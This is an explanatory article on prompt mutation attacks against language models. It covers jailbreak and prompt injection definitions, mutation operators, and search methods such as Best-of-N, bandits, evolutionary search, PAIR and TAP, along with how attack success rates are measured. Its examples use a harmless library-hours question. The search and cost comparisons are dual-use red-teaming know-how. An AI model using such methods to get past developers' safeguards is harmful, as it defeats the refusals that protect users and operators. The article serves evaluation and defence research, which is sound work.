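# Robustness of language models to prompt mutation attacks

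## What is a prompt mutation attack?

In a prompt mutation attack, an attacker rewrites a request that a language model would normally refuse, then sends the model the rewritten versions in the hope that it will answer one. The changes can be as small as a misspelled word or as large as a translation into another language, but the request is meant to keep its meaning. The attacker doesn't need to know how the model works internally and only has to send text and read the replies. Researchers and AI companies use the same procedure to test models. If a model refuses a request in plain English but answers it when the capitalization is scrambled, either the refusal depended on the form of the request or the model would sometimes have answered the original anyway.

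### Why the same request can get two answers

Chat models commonly refuse a prompt on one attempt and answer it on another, because they sample their replies. A model builds its reply one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. At each step, it computes a probability for every possible next token, and the software picks one at random according to those probabilities. A setting called temperature controls how often the software picks a token other than the most likely one. Early tokens strongly affect the rest of the reply, so an early random pick can lead to a refusal or an answer. For example, a reply that opens with an apology usually goes on to refuse.

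*The Instability of Safety* (Larsen, 2025) measured how often a model's verdict on the same harmful prompt changes between runs. Four small open models, of 7 to 12 billion parameters, received each of 876 harmful prompts 20 times, once for each combination of four temperatures and five random seeds (the numbers that start the random draw). Each response was judged a refusal, a partial answer or a full answer. Depending on the model, 18% to 28% of the prompts received more than one verdict. One request for a copyrighted passage drew ten refusals, seven partial answers and three full ones. On Llama 3.1 8B, nine in ten copyright requests were unstable by Larsen's threshold, compared with about one in five hacking requests and no self-harm requests, so chance seems to matter most where the line between harmful and harmless is unclear. Even at temperature 0, where the software always takes the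 most likely token, the verdict changed for 5% to 12% of prompts. Larsen attributes this to rounding differences in the hardware and to inconsistency in the model that judged the responses.

Large commercial models may be more consistent than these. Still, in any test of mutations, a rewritten prompt that succeeds on the tenth try has outperformed the original only if the original would have failed all ten times.

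The form of a request also matters, and the usual explanation is how models are trained. A developer first trains a model on a large and varied body of text, from which it picks up misspellings, many languages, codes and file formats. Safety training then teaches it to refuse, using a much narrower set of examples. *Jailbroken* (Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt, 2023) calls the resulting gap "mismatched generalization", meaning that the model can still understand a request in some unusual form, but its training to refuse does not extend to that form. Rewrites that change only the form of a request rely on this gap. The paper's clearest example is Base64, a standard way of writing data as letters and digits. The GPT-4 and Claude models of early 2023 could read requests in Base64 and answered some that they refused in English. Wei and colleagues inferred their explanation from the models' behaviour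 and presented it as a hypothesis. The paper also describes another weakness, "competing objectives", in which a prompt sets the model's training to follow instructions against its training to refuse, for instance by dictating how the reply must begin.

Shida, Imai and Kansa (2026), in *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment*, restated the hypothesis and tested it with 70 prompts on gpt-oss-20b, an open-weight model from OpenAI. Some combinations of framings succeeded far more often than a single framing did. This supports the hypothesis only weakly, because the test was small and one of the framings gave the model an expert role, which may well work through competing objectives instead.

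Safety training has also changed since 2023. According to *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (2025), OpenAI used refusal training for o3 but "safe-completion" training for GPT-5 Thinking, which teaches the model to give a safe reply rather than simply comply or refuse. A newer model may therefore respond to a mutated prompt with only the harmless part of an answer, and evaluators have to decide how to score that response.

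### The threat model and a single attempt

A threat model specifies what an attacker can and cannot do. Here the attacker has *black-box access*, meaning they can send inputs and read outputs but cannot see the model's weights, gradients or internal states. An attacker with the weights could compute gradients, which show which small change to an input would most raise the probability of a given reply. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy from the US standards institute NIST, calls the ability to send inputs and read outputs query access and notes that the level of access varies. Some services let the user set the temperature or see token probabilities, while others return only text. *Compositional Jailbreaking* (Bugnot, Choi and colleagues, 2026) adopts a strict version, in which the attacker uses the ordinary chat interface, cannot change the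 developer's standing instructions (the *system prompt*) and knows nothing about the safety filters. The attacker can still use earlier replies to choose the next variant.

The *goal* is the underlying request that the evaluator wants answered. A *mutation operator* is a rule that turns one prompt into another while keeping its intent, and its *channel* is the part or medium of the input that it changes: characters, wording, language, formatting, image or audio. An *attempt* is one mutated prompt, sent once, together with its response. The *judge* decides whether the response counts as a success, and may be a person, a rule that looks for stock refusal phrases, or another language model. The *query budget* is the number of attempts that the attack may use. For example, *Counterfactual Explainable Incremental Prompt Attack Analysis on Large Language Models* (Shu, Jin and colleagues, 2024)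 limits each prompt to 50 rounds.

Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, supply a notation in which one attempt looks like this:

*P* → *P′* = *τ*(*P*) → *R* = *L*(*P′*; *φ*) → *J*(*R*; *P*) = 0 or 1

*P* is the goal in its plain wording, *τ* the operator and *P′* the mutated prompt. *L* is the model, *φ* its settings (temperature, system prompt and so on), *R* the response and *J* the judge. Suppose a developer trained a model to refuse questions about library opening hours. The goal is "What time does the library close on Sunday?" An operator scrambles the capitalization, the model replies "At five", and the judge records a 1.

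The judge compares the response with the original request, *P*, not with *P′*, so a fluent answer to a different question does not count as a success. Wei and colleagues gave such cases a separate label, "unclear", such as when a model asked about a bomb explains how to make a bath bomb. Judges also make mistakes. Chouldechova and colleagues distinguish the judge used in an experiment from the ideal criterion it stands in for, and they regard the stand-in as often highly imperfect. When Larsen had two language models label the same responses, their labels agreed 89% of the time.

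### Five operators on one sentence

The library question shows what common operators do. Slashes in the last row mark line breaks.

| Operator | Channel | Result | Did the meaning survive? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typo | Characters | What time does the libary close on Sunday? | Yes |
| Random capitals | Characters | whAt tImE dOes The liBRary clOse oN SunDay? | Yes |
| Paraphrase | Wording | How late does the library stay open on Sunday? | Yes; the same fact answers both |
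| Translation | Language | À quelle heure la bibliothèque ferme-t-elle le dimanche ? | Nearly; the French means every Sunday, the English may mean the next one |
| Layout change | Formatting | Place: library / Day: Sunday / Wanted: closing time | Mostly; the reader has to infer the question |

These verdicts apply only to the examples in the table, not to each operator in general. The typo in the table comes from deleting a letter inside a word, one of four kinds of typo that Shu and colleagues use. The others insert a space, swap two inner letters, or substitute a character that looks similar or is nearby on the keyboard. Deleting the "m" in "time" would produce "tie", which changes the meaning of the sentence. A paraphrase can drift further from the original meaning without looking wrong. For example, "Is the library open on Sunday evening?" looks like an acceptable paraphrase but is a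 different question.

*Deactivating Refusal Triggers* (2026), a study of models that refuse harmless requests, offers a usable scale for such drift. A level 1 rewrite changes only the words and keeps every entity, event and action. A level 2 rewrite may drop one of these, and a level 3 rewrite any number. "What time does the library close?" is at level 2 because it leaves out Sunday. Only level 1 rewrites count as mutations under the definition used here.

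The difference affects results. In *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* (2026), models stopped refusing when the researchers asked them to explain a subject instead of producing material that a reader could use. A judge that scored those explanations as successes would be counting answers to an easier question. Some researchers screen for this. Shu and colleagues accepted a rewritten sentence only if it shared enough word sequences with the original, as measured by a score called BLEU, and GPT-4 also found the two similar. The BLEU check is crude, since it would favour the misplaced tie over a good translation.

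Papers also differ on what counts as a mutation. *DeepSeek Robustness Against Semantic-Character Dual-Space Mutated Prompt Injection* (Ren, Pan and colleagues, 2026) sorts its operators into meaning-level and character-level sets. The meaning-level set contains synonyms and changes of tone, but also invented professional settings placed around the request, which add to the prompt instead of restating it.

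### What counts as failure

A *jailbreak* is an input that gets a model to answer a request its developer trained it to refuse. The model fails if it answers the request.

*Prompt injection* is an input, often hidden in outside data, that makes a model follow the attacker's instructions instead of its operator's or user's. Suppose a library's chat assistant reads a web page with a hidden line telling it to recommend a certain bookshop. The assistant fails if it obeys that line, even though it has no rule against naming bookshops. Vassilev and colleagues call this form indirect because the attacker controls a document and not the conversation. In direct injection, the attacker is the user and types instructions meant to override the developer's.

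Prompt injection and jailbreaking can overlap, since an injected instruction may itself be a jailbreak. People also use the terms loosely. Willison (2024) complained that people keep writing "prompt injection" when they mean jailbreaking, and Ren and colleagues use "prompt injection" for attacks that would count as jailbreaks here. Small changes of form also affect prompt injection, and can weaken an attack. Willison quotes researchers who rewrote injected text to look less like the formatting that marks who is speaking in a conversation. The meaning was the same to a human reader, but average attack success fell from 61% to 10%.

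Other attacks only make a model give wrong answers on ordinary tasks that have right ones, without breaking any rule or overriding anyone's instructions. *Adversarial Examples for Evaluating Reading Comprehension Systems* (Jia and Liang, 2017) added distracting sentences to passages without changing the correct answers, and the average score of sixteen systems fell from 75% to 36%. *Black-box Generation of Adversarial Text Sequences to Evade Deep Learning Classifiers* (Gao, Lanchantin and colleagues, 2018) caused a similar drop in the accuracy of text classifiers by altering a few characters in the most important words. Those systems long predate chat models, but the distinction between causing errors and breaking rules is still useful, because a misspelling that confuses a model may lower its accuracy and, for the same reason, make a jailbreak fail.

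### From line noise to prompt fuzzers

The method comes from software testing. In the autumn of 1988, Barton Miller, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin, was working from home over a telephone line during a thunderstorm. Miller recalls in UW-Madison's *Foreword for Fuzz Testing Book* that the storm added stray characters to the commands, and that he was surprised when these crashed common Unix programs. Miller set the problem as a class project and called the random input "fuzz". Only one of the three student groups got crashes. Miller, Fredriksen and So published that group's results in 1990 in *An Empirical Study of the Reliability of UNIX Utilities*, reporting that they had crashed 25% to 33% of the utility programs on every version of Unix they tried.

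Early fuzzers generated fresh random input each time. Later ones modified a valid input, which is where the word "mutation" comes from. Fuzzing's counterpart to the judge is a very simple test called an oracle, which fails the program if it crashes or hangs. *Introduction to Fuzz Testing* (2025), a textbook chapter, gives the example of a compiler that prints the Gettysburg Address in Latin and still passes because it did not crash. A language model almost never crashes, so a prompt fuzzer needs a judge that can assess the content of the reply.

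Prompt mutation attacks build on the adversarial example, an idea from machine learning. In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) showed that a barely perceptible change to an image could make a network misclassify it, and that the same change could make another network, trained on different data, misclassify it too. They found the change by maximising the network's error. Later work, such as that of Gao and colleagues, applied the idea to text and to attackers without access to the network's internals.

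*GPTFUZZER* (Yu, Lin and colleagues, 2023) combined these two lines of work. The researchers had noticed that an updated version of GPT-3.5 refused a jailbreak template that had worked on its predecessor, and that adding text to the start of the template made it work on both. Their program, modelled on the software fuzzer AFL, started with a pool of human-written templates, each with a slot for a question. It picked a template, mutated it, inserted the question, queried the model and passed the reply to a judge. The mutations changed only the template, and successful templates were added to the pool. The paper reported success rates above 90% against ChatGPT and Llama-2, but these were 2023 models, and the figure doesn't indicate how current models would perform. *PROMPTFUZZ* (Yu, Shao and colleagues, 2024) applied the same method to prompt injection. It used a language model to rewrite the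 prompts, because the random bit flips of software fuzzing would destroy their meaning.

### Why testers work from the outside

Outside testers often have to use black-box attacks, which don't require access to a model's weights. After 2021 companies increasingly offered their models only as online services, and Ren and colleagues say black-box research became dominant then. Developers have the weights, but testing through the public interface lets them cover the whole product, including its system prompt and filters. Such tests also don't have to be adapted to a model's architecture.

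The main argument for automating these attacks is that it saves labour. Yu and colleagues argued in 2023 that hand-written attacks take expertise and time, miss whatever their writers don't think of, and cannot keep up with the number of models and versions. Every update can change what a model refuses, so testers have to repeat their tests, and rerunning a set of mutation operators costs little more than the queries.

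A robustness test covers only the kind of attacker it simulates. Vassilev and colleagues point out that an attacker can use gradients to optimise a prompt on an open-weight model and then try it on a closed one. A tester who samples random typos and paraphrases is unlikely to find that prompt.

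## How are mutated prompts generated and searched?

An attacker with a set of mutation operators needs a search procedure to choose which variant to send next. Ten operators give 1,110 different sequences of up to three steps, even before counting the random choices inside each operator, such as which letters to capitalize. Search procedures differ mainly in how they handle failed attempts. Some draw variants at random, and others favour operators that have worked before, create new variants from the best ones so far, or have a second language model do the rewriting.

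*Guarding the Guardrails* (2025), a taxonomy of jailbreaks, classifies an attack as genetic if it uses a genetic algorithm, regardless of how it produces individual mutations.

### Random sampling

The simplest procedure is Best-of-N, which *Best-of-N Jailbreaking* introduced for text, images and audio. In the notation used above, with *P* as the goal, *L* as the model and *J* as the judge, it looks like this:

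```
repeat up to N times:
    P′ ← P with randomly drawn mutations
    R  ← L(P′)
    if J(R; P) = 1, stop: success
```

A failed attempt has no effect on the next one, so an attacker can send all N variants at once. The procedure uses the judge only to decide when to stop.

Since models sample their replies, an attacker could also send the same variant again. *Escaping Alignment* (2026) proves that this is never better than sending a new variant, as long as both take the same resources. Suppose half of all variants succeed 80% of the time and the other half never do. Trying one random variant twice gives a 48% chance of at least one success, because half the time the attacker has picked a variant that never succeeds. Trying two different random variants raises the chance to 64%.

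An attacker limited by computation can benefit from generating several replies to each prompt variant, because the model can reuse its processing of the prompt. If processing a new variant takes as much computation as generating one reply, the best number is about four replies per variant, according to the paper's fitted model. An attacker limited by the number of attempts should use a new variant every time.

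### Choosing operators by their record

A bandit algorithm keeps a record of which operators have worked. The name comes from slot machines: a gambler facing several machines with unknown payouts has to divide a limited number of coins between trying them out and playing the one that has paid best. Ren and colleagues treat each operator as a machine and give it the value

*Q* = (successes + 1) / (trials + 2)

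The added 1 and 2 give an untried operator a value of ½ instead of an undefined 0/0. With probability ε = 0.2, the search explores by picking an operator at random. Otherwise it exploits by picking the operator with the highest *Q*.

```
repeat until the query budget runs out:
    with probability ε, m ← a random operator
    otherwise, m ← the operator with the highest Q
    P′ ← m(current prompt); query the model; judge the reply
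    update the successes and trials of m
    after a promising success, hill-climb from P′
```

Here are three steps with invented counts. At the start, typos have succeeded in 1 of 8 trials and paraphrases in 2 of 6, and layout changes are untried.

| Step | Choice | Outcome | *Q*, typo | *Q*, paraphrase | *Q*, layout |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | | | 2/10 = 0.20 | 3/8 = 0.38 | 1/2 = 0.50 |
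| 1 | Exploit: layout | Failure | 0.20 | 0.38 | 1/3 = 0.33 |
| 2 | Exploit: paraphrase | Success | 0.20 | 4/9 = 0.44 | 0.33 |
| 3 | Explore: typo, by chance | Failure | 2/11 = 0.18 | 0.44 | 0.33 |

The layout change went first only because it was untried. Each failure lowers the value of the operator that was tried, but by less as that operator's trials add up. Before the first success, every operator's value is 1/(trials + 2), so a bandit that exploits the highest value always picks the operator with the fewest trials and simply cycles through the operators. This bandit has almost no advantage over random choice against a model that refuses nearly everything.

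Hill climbing is the local part of the search. It makes one small change to a prompt, keeps the change if the prompt's score goes up, and repeats. Ren and colleagues start it only from a successful prompt that is closer to the original text than their best earlier successes were on average, or that took fewer queries to find, and they run it for at most five steps. Their version therefore doesn't help with goals for which no prompt has yet succeeded.

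A bandit can also use what it learns on one goal to attack the next. Shukla, Ritik and colleagues (2026), in *Jailbreaking for the Average Jane*, gave a bandit 70 known jailbreaks to choose from, many of them more elaborate than the mutations discussed here. Trying all 70 on each of their 9,036 training requests would have taken more than 630,000 calls to the model. The bandit instead tries one jailbreak per request, shifts probability towards those that succeed, and then applies what it has learned to new requests. On OpenAI's gpt-oss models, it raised success by around 40% over the single jailbreak that did best on average across all 15 models tested. The best jailbreak evidently depends on the model, which makes it useful to keep a record of what has worked.

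GPTFUZZER can use the same idea to choose templates instead of operators. In *Fair ASR*, He, Wen and colleagues (2026) ran it with a rule that favours templates that have worked often or been tried only a few times. GPTFUZZER and PROMPTFUZZ closely resemble evolutionary search because both reuse their successful mutants.

### Evolving a population

An evolutionary search works on a group of prompts at once. It needs a *fitness* score that can rank them, including those that failed.

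```
fill a population with variants of the goal
repeat for a fixed number of generations:
    query the model with each prompt; score its fitness
    if a reply counts as a success, stop
    selection: choose parents, favouring high fitness
    crossover: swap parts between pairs of parents
    mutation:  change a few words in each child
    the children and the best parents form the next population
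```

Suppose one parent is "Hello. What time does the library close on Sunday? Thanks in advance." and the other is "I'm planning my weekend. How late does the library stay open on Sunday? A short answer is fine." Crossover could replace the first parent's question with the second parent's. Mutation might then change "Hello" to "Hi".

Sun and Karafili, in *An Evolutionary Black-Box Framework for Adversarial Prompt Generation in Large Language Models*, built two evolutionary searches. Their genetic algorithm had a population of 10 and used crossover. Their evolution strategy had a population of 14, kept the two fittest prompts as parents and relied on mutation alone. Both ran for up to eight generations, or about 80 queries per goal for the genetic algorithm and 112 for the evolution strategy. Fitness combined a safety classifier's estimate of how harmful the exchange was (weighted 0.8) with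 similarity to the original goal (weighted 0.2), plus a small bonus for replies containing phrases typical of a helpful answer. Failed attempts can therefore still guide the search, since a hesitant refusal can outrank a flat one. But if all the refusals look alike, the ranking depends largely on similarity to the goal, which is a poor indicator of what would get an answer.

*Automated Adversarial Prompts Generation Against Black-Box Large Language Models* (Sun, 2025), an undergraduate report, found success rates of 28.7% for a genetic algorithm and 37.7% for an evolution strategy on well-aligned models. A white-box genetic attack, which can read the model's token probabilities, reached 32.7% under the same limit on generations. These figures show no clear benefit from access to the model's internals.

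In the conference paper, by contrast, the white-box attack AutoDAN outperformed both the genetic algorithm and the evolution strategy. On Llama-2 7B, a 2023 model, running with its system prompt, the two versions of AutoDAN reached 37.9% and 61.3%, compared with 23.5% for the genetic algorithm and 30.3% for the evolution strategy. Even this comparison is questionable, because Sun and Karafili say it used a different set of requests from their main experiment, yet they list identical scores for their own methods in both.

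The figures also don't show how much evolution itself contributed. Plain requests succeeded 0.9% of the time on the same model, but the starting population already contained known jailbreak templates surrounded by distracting text. A fairer baseline would send those starting prompts without evolving them. The evolution strategy may also have beaten the genetic algorithm partly because it was allowed 40% more queries. Any reply without a stock refusal phrase counted as a success, so the true rates are probably lower.

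Shelar and Desell (2026), in *ToxSearch*, compared twelve operators inside one evolutionary search. They started with 100 harmful questions, ran 50 generations against Llama 3.1 8B and repeated the whole search ten times. Fitness was the toxicity of the reply, on a scale from 0 to 1, according to Google's Perspective API. A second copy of Llama carried out the mutations. Shelar and Desell concluded that local word edits are steadier than global rewrites, and their figures support this in one sense:

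| Operator | Unusable mutants | Mutants that joined the top group | Spread of score changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replace a word with its antonym | 5% | 6.3% | 0.12 |
| Replace a word with a synonym | 13% | 5.9% | 0.12 |
| Mask a word and fill the gap | 28% | 5.6% | 0.12 |
| Paraphrase | 40% | 3.0% | 0.13 |
| Change the style | 41% | 2.5% | 0.13 |
| Rewrite using the ten best prompts as examples | 44% | 8.3% | 0.11 |

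Word edits produced usable prompts far more often than global rewrites did, but the standard deviation of score changes was almost the same for every operator. Most failures occurred because the mutating model refused to write the new prompt or ignored its instructions, so a more compliant model could narrow the gap. The most productive operator, however, was a global rewrite that used the ten best prompts as examples. Antonym replacement was the steadiest operator in the table, but it usually changes a prompt's meaning, so it isn't a mutation in the sense used here.

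With every operator, the average mutant scored lower than its parents. Progress came from selection, which kept the few that scored higher.

### Rewriting with a second model

In the last family, a language model reads the failed attempt and writes the next one. The best-known version is Prompt Automatic Iterative Refinement (PAIR).

```
P′ ← P
repeat until success or the query budget runs out:
    R ← L(P′); v ← the judge's verdict on R
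    if v = 1, stop: success
    P′ ← attacker model's rewrite, given P′, R and v
```

A failure is much more informative here than in the other families. If a model refused the library question because it "cannot discuss staff schedules", the attacker model could clarify in the next version that the question is about the building. A related method, Tree of Attacks with Pruning (TAP), explores several lines of rewriting at once and drops the unpromising ones. He and colleagues ran it with three rewrites per prompt, at most ten surviving prompts and ten rounds.

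It is less clear that attacker models make good use of this information. When *Diversity Helps Jailbreak Large Language Models* (2024) examined TAP, the judge's scores jumped straight from 1 (a harmless reply) to 10 (a full success) instead of rising gradually as the rewrites improved. When every rewrite scores 1, the scores don't show the attacker model which one came closest to succeeding.

*A Red-Team Study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 Models* (2026) found that 247 of TAP's 477 successes against Claude Fable 5 came at the first step, with few after the third. It concludes that deeper refinement brings diminishing returns. Some of that decline would occur even if feedback worked well, because the easiest goals succeed early, leaving the hard ones for later rounds. A proper test of the feedback's value would give a second group of attacker models the same number of tries without showing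 them the target's replies.

Results also depend on which model rewrites the prompt. *Capability-Based Scaling Laws for LLM Red-Teaming* evaluated more than 500 pairs of attacker and target models and found that more capable models make better attackers. A low success rate for PAIR may therefore be due to a weak attacker as much as to a robust target.

### Discarding mutants that change the question

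All four families can drift away from the goal, and a search that rewards success will favour drift if an easier question gets an answer. One remedy is to filter the mutants before sending them. Moshood, Bolante and colleagues (2026), in *Specification-Based Testing of Large Language Models*, do this in a tester called LEST, which checks whether models behave as their developers' published safety documents claim. LEST picks prompts and operators at random and pays no attention to the target's replies while generating mutants. A mutant stays in the pool if it passes four automatic checks:

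- **Grammar.** A classifier trained to recognise acceptable sentences gives it a score of at least 0.5.
- **Naturalness.** Its perplexity, a measure of how surprising a language model finds the text, is no more than twice that of the original prompt.
- **Meaning.** Its embedding, a list of numbers that represents the meaning of a text, has a cosine similarity of at least 0.80 with that of the original. LEST skips this check for an operator that deliberately swaps one social group for another.
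- **Novelty.** It is no more than 95% similar, character by character, to the original or to the prompt it came from.

After generation, LEST raises the similarity threshold to 0.85 and requires a larger difference in wording from both the original prompt and its other mutants. The wording requirement largely determines the size of the test. The loosest setting that Moshood and colleagues tried kept 11,081 mutants, and the strictest kept 205, which covered only 48 of the 97 original prompts. They chose a setting in between. For two of the three subject areas, they then removed mutants that a safety classifier no longer classified as harmful, which left 1,836.

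Human checking was still needed after filtering. Automatic judges flagged 312 cases in which Claude Opus 4.8 or GPT-5.5 refused the original prompt but seemed to answer a mutant. Human reviewers confirmed that the mutant kept the original intent and received a real answer in only 19 of them. The rest include replies the judges misread as well as mutants that changed the question, so these counts don't give an error rate for the filters alone.

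A mutant that asks a different question could pass these checks. "What time does the library open on Sunday?" is grammatical, natural and very close in wording to the question about closing time, and an embedding would probably place the two near each other. The same checks would reject many good character mutants. Random capitals don't change the meaning, but they make the text improbable under a language model, so these mutants would probably fail on naturalness. LEST's thresholds suit its own operators, which change words and sentence structure, and would need adjusting for typos or encodings.

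A safety classifier used as an intent filter can label harmful prompts as harmless. For this reason, Moshood and colleagues did not apply theirs to prompts about fairness and bias. ReNeLLM, an attack that rewrites a request and embeds it in a larger task, uses a similar filter and repeats the rewriting whenever the result is no longer classified as harmful. The filter may therefore reject a rewrite that hides its intent well, even though a person would recognise the same request.

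### What each search costs

He and colleagues compared eleven attacks by giving each the same number of calls to the target model. They measured effort in calls because every black-box attack has to query the target, and because repeated harmful queries can lead a provider to limit or suspend an account. The table shows average results for five models, the newest from 2025, with up to 100 calls for each of 200 goals. They did not test an attack that uses a bandit algorithm to choose among mutation operators.

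| Family | Feedback it needs | Success rate and average target calls | What a replication has to match |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random sampling | Success or failure, only to stop | Best-of-N: 81.3%, 42.5 calls | Operators and how strongly they act |
| Bandit with hill climbing | Success or failure, plus a score for climbing | Not tested | Also ε, starting prompts and scoring rule |
| Evolutionary search | Usually a graded score | GPTFUZZER: 43.7%, 62.4 calls; AutoDAN: 27.7%, 80.4 calls | Also population settings and the scoring model |
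| Rewriting by a second model | The reply and a verdict or score | PAIR: 60.8%, 47.8 calls; TAP: 70.3%, 40.3 calls | Also the attacker model, its instructions and temperature |

Random sampling (Best-of-N) did better than every attack that used a second model except ReNeLLM, which averaged a 98.7% success rate with 3.9 target calls but needed many more calls to its attacker model. The ranking depends on the call budget. On Llama 3.1 8B, TAP led Best-of-N 60.5% to 43.5% after five calls, but Best-of-N led 96.0% to 91.5% after a hundred. In a separate test with 20 calls and a stricter judge, TAP reached 50% on GPT-5 and 43% on Claude Sonnet 4.6, while Best-of-N reached 7% and 12%. Feedback seems to matter most when few calls are allowed. The attacker model in these tests had only 7 billion parameters, so a stronger one might well widen TAP's lead.

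In *Systematic Scaling Analysis of Jailbreak Attacks in Large Language Models*, Wang, Balashankar and Chandrasekaran (2026) measured the computation each attack used in floating-point operations (FLOPs, the basic arithmetic steps of a computer). They compared optimisation-based attacks, self-refinement by prompting, random sampling and genetic search, and fitted each attack's success against computation with a curve that rises quickly and then levels off. Prompting-based attacks tended to achieve more success than optimisation-based ones with the same computation. When both kinds of update began from the same starting state, the prompting updates made better progress.

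*Risk Under Pressure* (Ehghaghi, Ecsedi et al., 2026) compares how much computation different attacks use. The number of operations needed to run a model is roughly 2 × its parameters × the number of tokens. A random template attack runs the target model and a judge at each step, and PAIR also runs an attacker model. A gradient attack, which needs the target's weights, tests 128 candidate prompts at each step. To succeed on half the goals against Qwen2.5 7B, random templates needed an average of 23 trillion operations per goal, PAIR 39 trillion and the gradient attack 400 trillion. Here too, the attack that needed the least computation made no use of feedback, although after ten steps PAIR had succeeded on 97% of goals and random templates on 94%.

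Such totals leave out the work that went into the templates. *An Interpretable N-gram Perplexity Threat Model for Large Language Model Jailbreaks* (2024) points out that a lookup table of ready-made jailbreaks would add nothing to the total, and that developers are likely to patch newer models against the templates. Random character changes require no such prior work. They are also the easiest to replicate, since another team needs only the operators and their settings, while replicating PAIR requires the same attacker model to still be available.

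## What does an attack success rate measure?

An attack success rate (ASR) is the share of goals for which a judge decides that an attack succeeded within a stated number of attempts. Papers also use the term for several other quantities, which can differ threefold on the same set of results. The rate also depends on which goals the testers chose and how often their judge is wrong, so a higher rate doesn't always mean a weaker model or a better attack.

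### Three rates from one table

Suppose a developer has trained a model to refuse questions about opening hours and prices. An evaluator picks five such questions as goals and sends the model four mutated versions of each. The results for each goal are listed from left to right in the order the versions were sent, with a 1 marking a successful attack.

| Goal | Typo | Random capitals | Paraphrase | Translation |
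|---|---|---|---|---|
| When does the library close? | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| When does the pool open? | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| What does the museum charge? | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| When does the park close? | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| When does the market start? | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

*Success per query* is the number of successes divided by the number of attempts, here 5/20, or 25%. *ASR@1* is the share of goals with a success on the first attempt. Only the library question had one, so ASR@1 is 1/5, or 20%. *ASR@4* is the share of goals with at least one success in four attempts, here 3/5, or 60%.

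Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, define ASR@1 and ASR@N as averages over random attempts, so the 20% is an estimate from one draw. Starting with one of the other columns would have given 40%, 20% or 20%. The average of all four is 25%, the same as success per query. ASR@1 and success per query always agree on average if every goal gets the same number of attempts, but they differ if the attacker moves on to the next goal after a success, as most attackers would. That attacker would send 14 of the 20 prompts and get 3 successes, or 21% per query, because stopping early removes attempts only on the easier goals. Ren and colleagues report success per query in their DeepSeek study, so their percentages can't be compared with an ASR@N.

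The label "Top-1" is also confusing because papers use it for different measures. Chouldechova and colleagues found that some papers use it for the share of goals with at least one success, which is 60% in the table. The GPTFUZZER paper uses it for the success rate of the single best template across all goals. If each column in the table were a template, that rate would be 40%, from random capitals.

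The choice of rate can also change which attack looks stronger. Feng and colleagues found that random text changes against GPT-4.1-mini had a lower ASR@1 than another attack, ADV-LLM, but a higher success rate by 15 attempts.

### Comparing like with like

Chouldechova and colleagues argue that comparing two success rates supports a conclusion about models or attacks only if the rates estimate comparable quantities (conceptual coherence) and measure them accurately (measurement validity). A drug trial that compared two-year survival on a new treatment with three-year survival on the old one would lack conceptual coherence, however many patients it enrolled. Confidence intervals don't fix this mismatch, because they only describe chance variation.

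The main example Chouldechova and colleagues give is a 2023 study by Huang and colleagues of Generation Exploitation, an attack that leaves the prompt unchanged and varies the settings that control how the model samples its reply. On Llama 2 13B Chat, the study reported a success rate of 0.89 for this attack and 0.31 for Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), which uses the model's gradients to build a string that is added to the prompt. But Generation Exploitation drew eight replies under each of 49 settings, or 392 per goal, and a scoring model picked the most promising one for the judge, while GCG got only one reply per goal. Even if each reply has only a 1% chance of success, the chance that at least one of 392 succeeds is 98% (1 − 0.99³⁹²). The two figures therefore don't show which attack is better. GCG took 500 steps to reach its final string, and Chouldechova and colleagues suggest that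 a best-of-392 rate over the strings from those steps would have been a closer match.

They then reran the experiment to test how much the sampling settings mattered. They used the same 100 prompts on the 7B and 13B chat models, drew 49 replies under each setting, and added two higher temperatures, 1.5 and 2.0. The 13B model's one-shot rate stayed at about 0.2 except at the highest temperatures, while its best-of-49 rate climbed as the temperature rose. The 7B model's one-shot rate rose more clearly with temperature.

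A higher temperature can raise the best-of-49 rate without changing the one-shot rate because it spreads the successes over more prompts. Suppose that 20 of 100 prompts succeed every time and the other 80 never do. The one-shot rate and the best-of-49 rate are both 20%. If every prompt instead succeeds one time in five, the one-shot rate is still 20%, but the best-of-49 rate is almost 100%. In the rerun, many prompts became less likely to succeed at high temperatures, while others went from almost no chance of success to a small one, which is often enough for at least one success in 49 tries.

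Freenor, Alvarez and colleagues (2025), in *Prompt Optimization and Evaluation for LLM Automated Red Teaming*, measured this kind of spread for individual attack prompts. They had GPT-4o write 384 prompts and sent each one 50 times to an application that also ran on GPT-4o. Many prompts almost never worked, while a smaller group worked fairly often. The average of these rates is the single-try rate, which can be the same for a set of prompts that all work occasionally and a set with a few reliable ones. An attacker who wants to reuse one prompt would prefer the set with reliable ones, although the other set would score higher on a best-of-N measure.

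### The resampling baseline

A fair baseline for a mutation attack is the unmodified prompt, sent the same number of times. Chu and colleagues compared 17 jailbreak methods on eight models, but gave each method about 50 attempts per goal and the plain prompts only one. Chouldechova and colleagues sent each of the 160 plain prompts from that comparison to Llama 2 7B Chat 50 times at temperature 2.0. At least one reply counted as a success for 83% of the prompts, up from the 31% that Chu and colleagues had reported for a single attempt. The best of the 17 methods had reached 88% on this model, and most of the others were below 60%.

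The two studies used different judges, so the 83% and 88% are not strictly comparable, and the 83% may well be too high. In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) ran a similar test on the same model, sending 50 unmodified requests 100 times each. They used a temperature of 0.8, the default in Ollama, a program for running models locally. The judge behind the 83% came from Huang and colleagues' study, and a classifier from that study counted 80% of the requests as successes. A model judge with detailed scoring instructions counted 50%, and an informal check by hand gave about 42%. Some replies were incoherent text containing words from the request, which is more common at a temperature of 2.0 than at 0.8.

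Even 42% is a high baseline for unmutated prompts. With a single attempt per request, the success rate for the same 50 requests on this model was 0% under every judge in the study. Llama 2 dates from 2023, and newer models may refuse more consistently, but evaluators need to run the baseline to find out.

Chouldechova and colleagues recommend Best-of-N as a stronger baseline. Comparing it with plain resampling shows how much its random mutations add to the success rate, and comparing a more elaborate search with Best-of-N shows how much the search adds.

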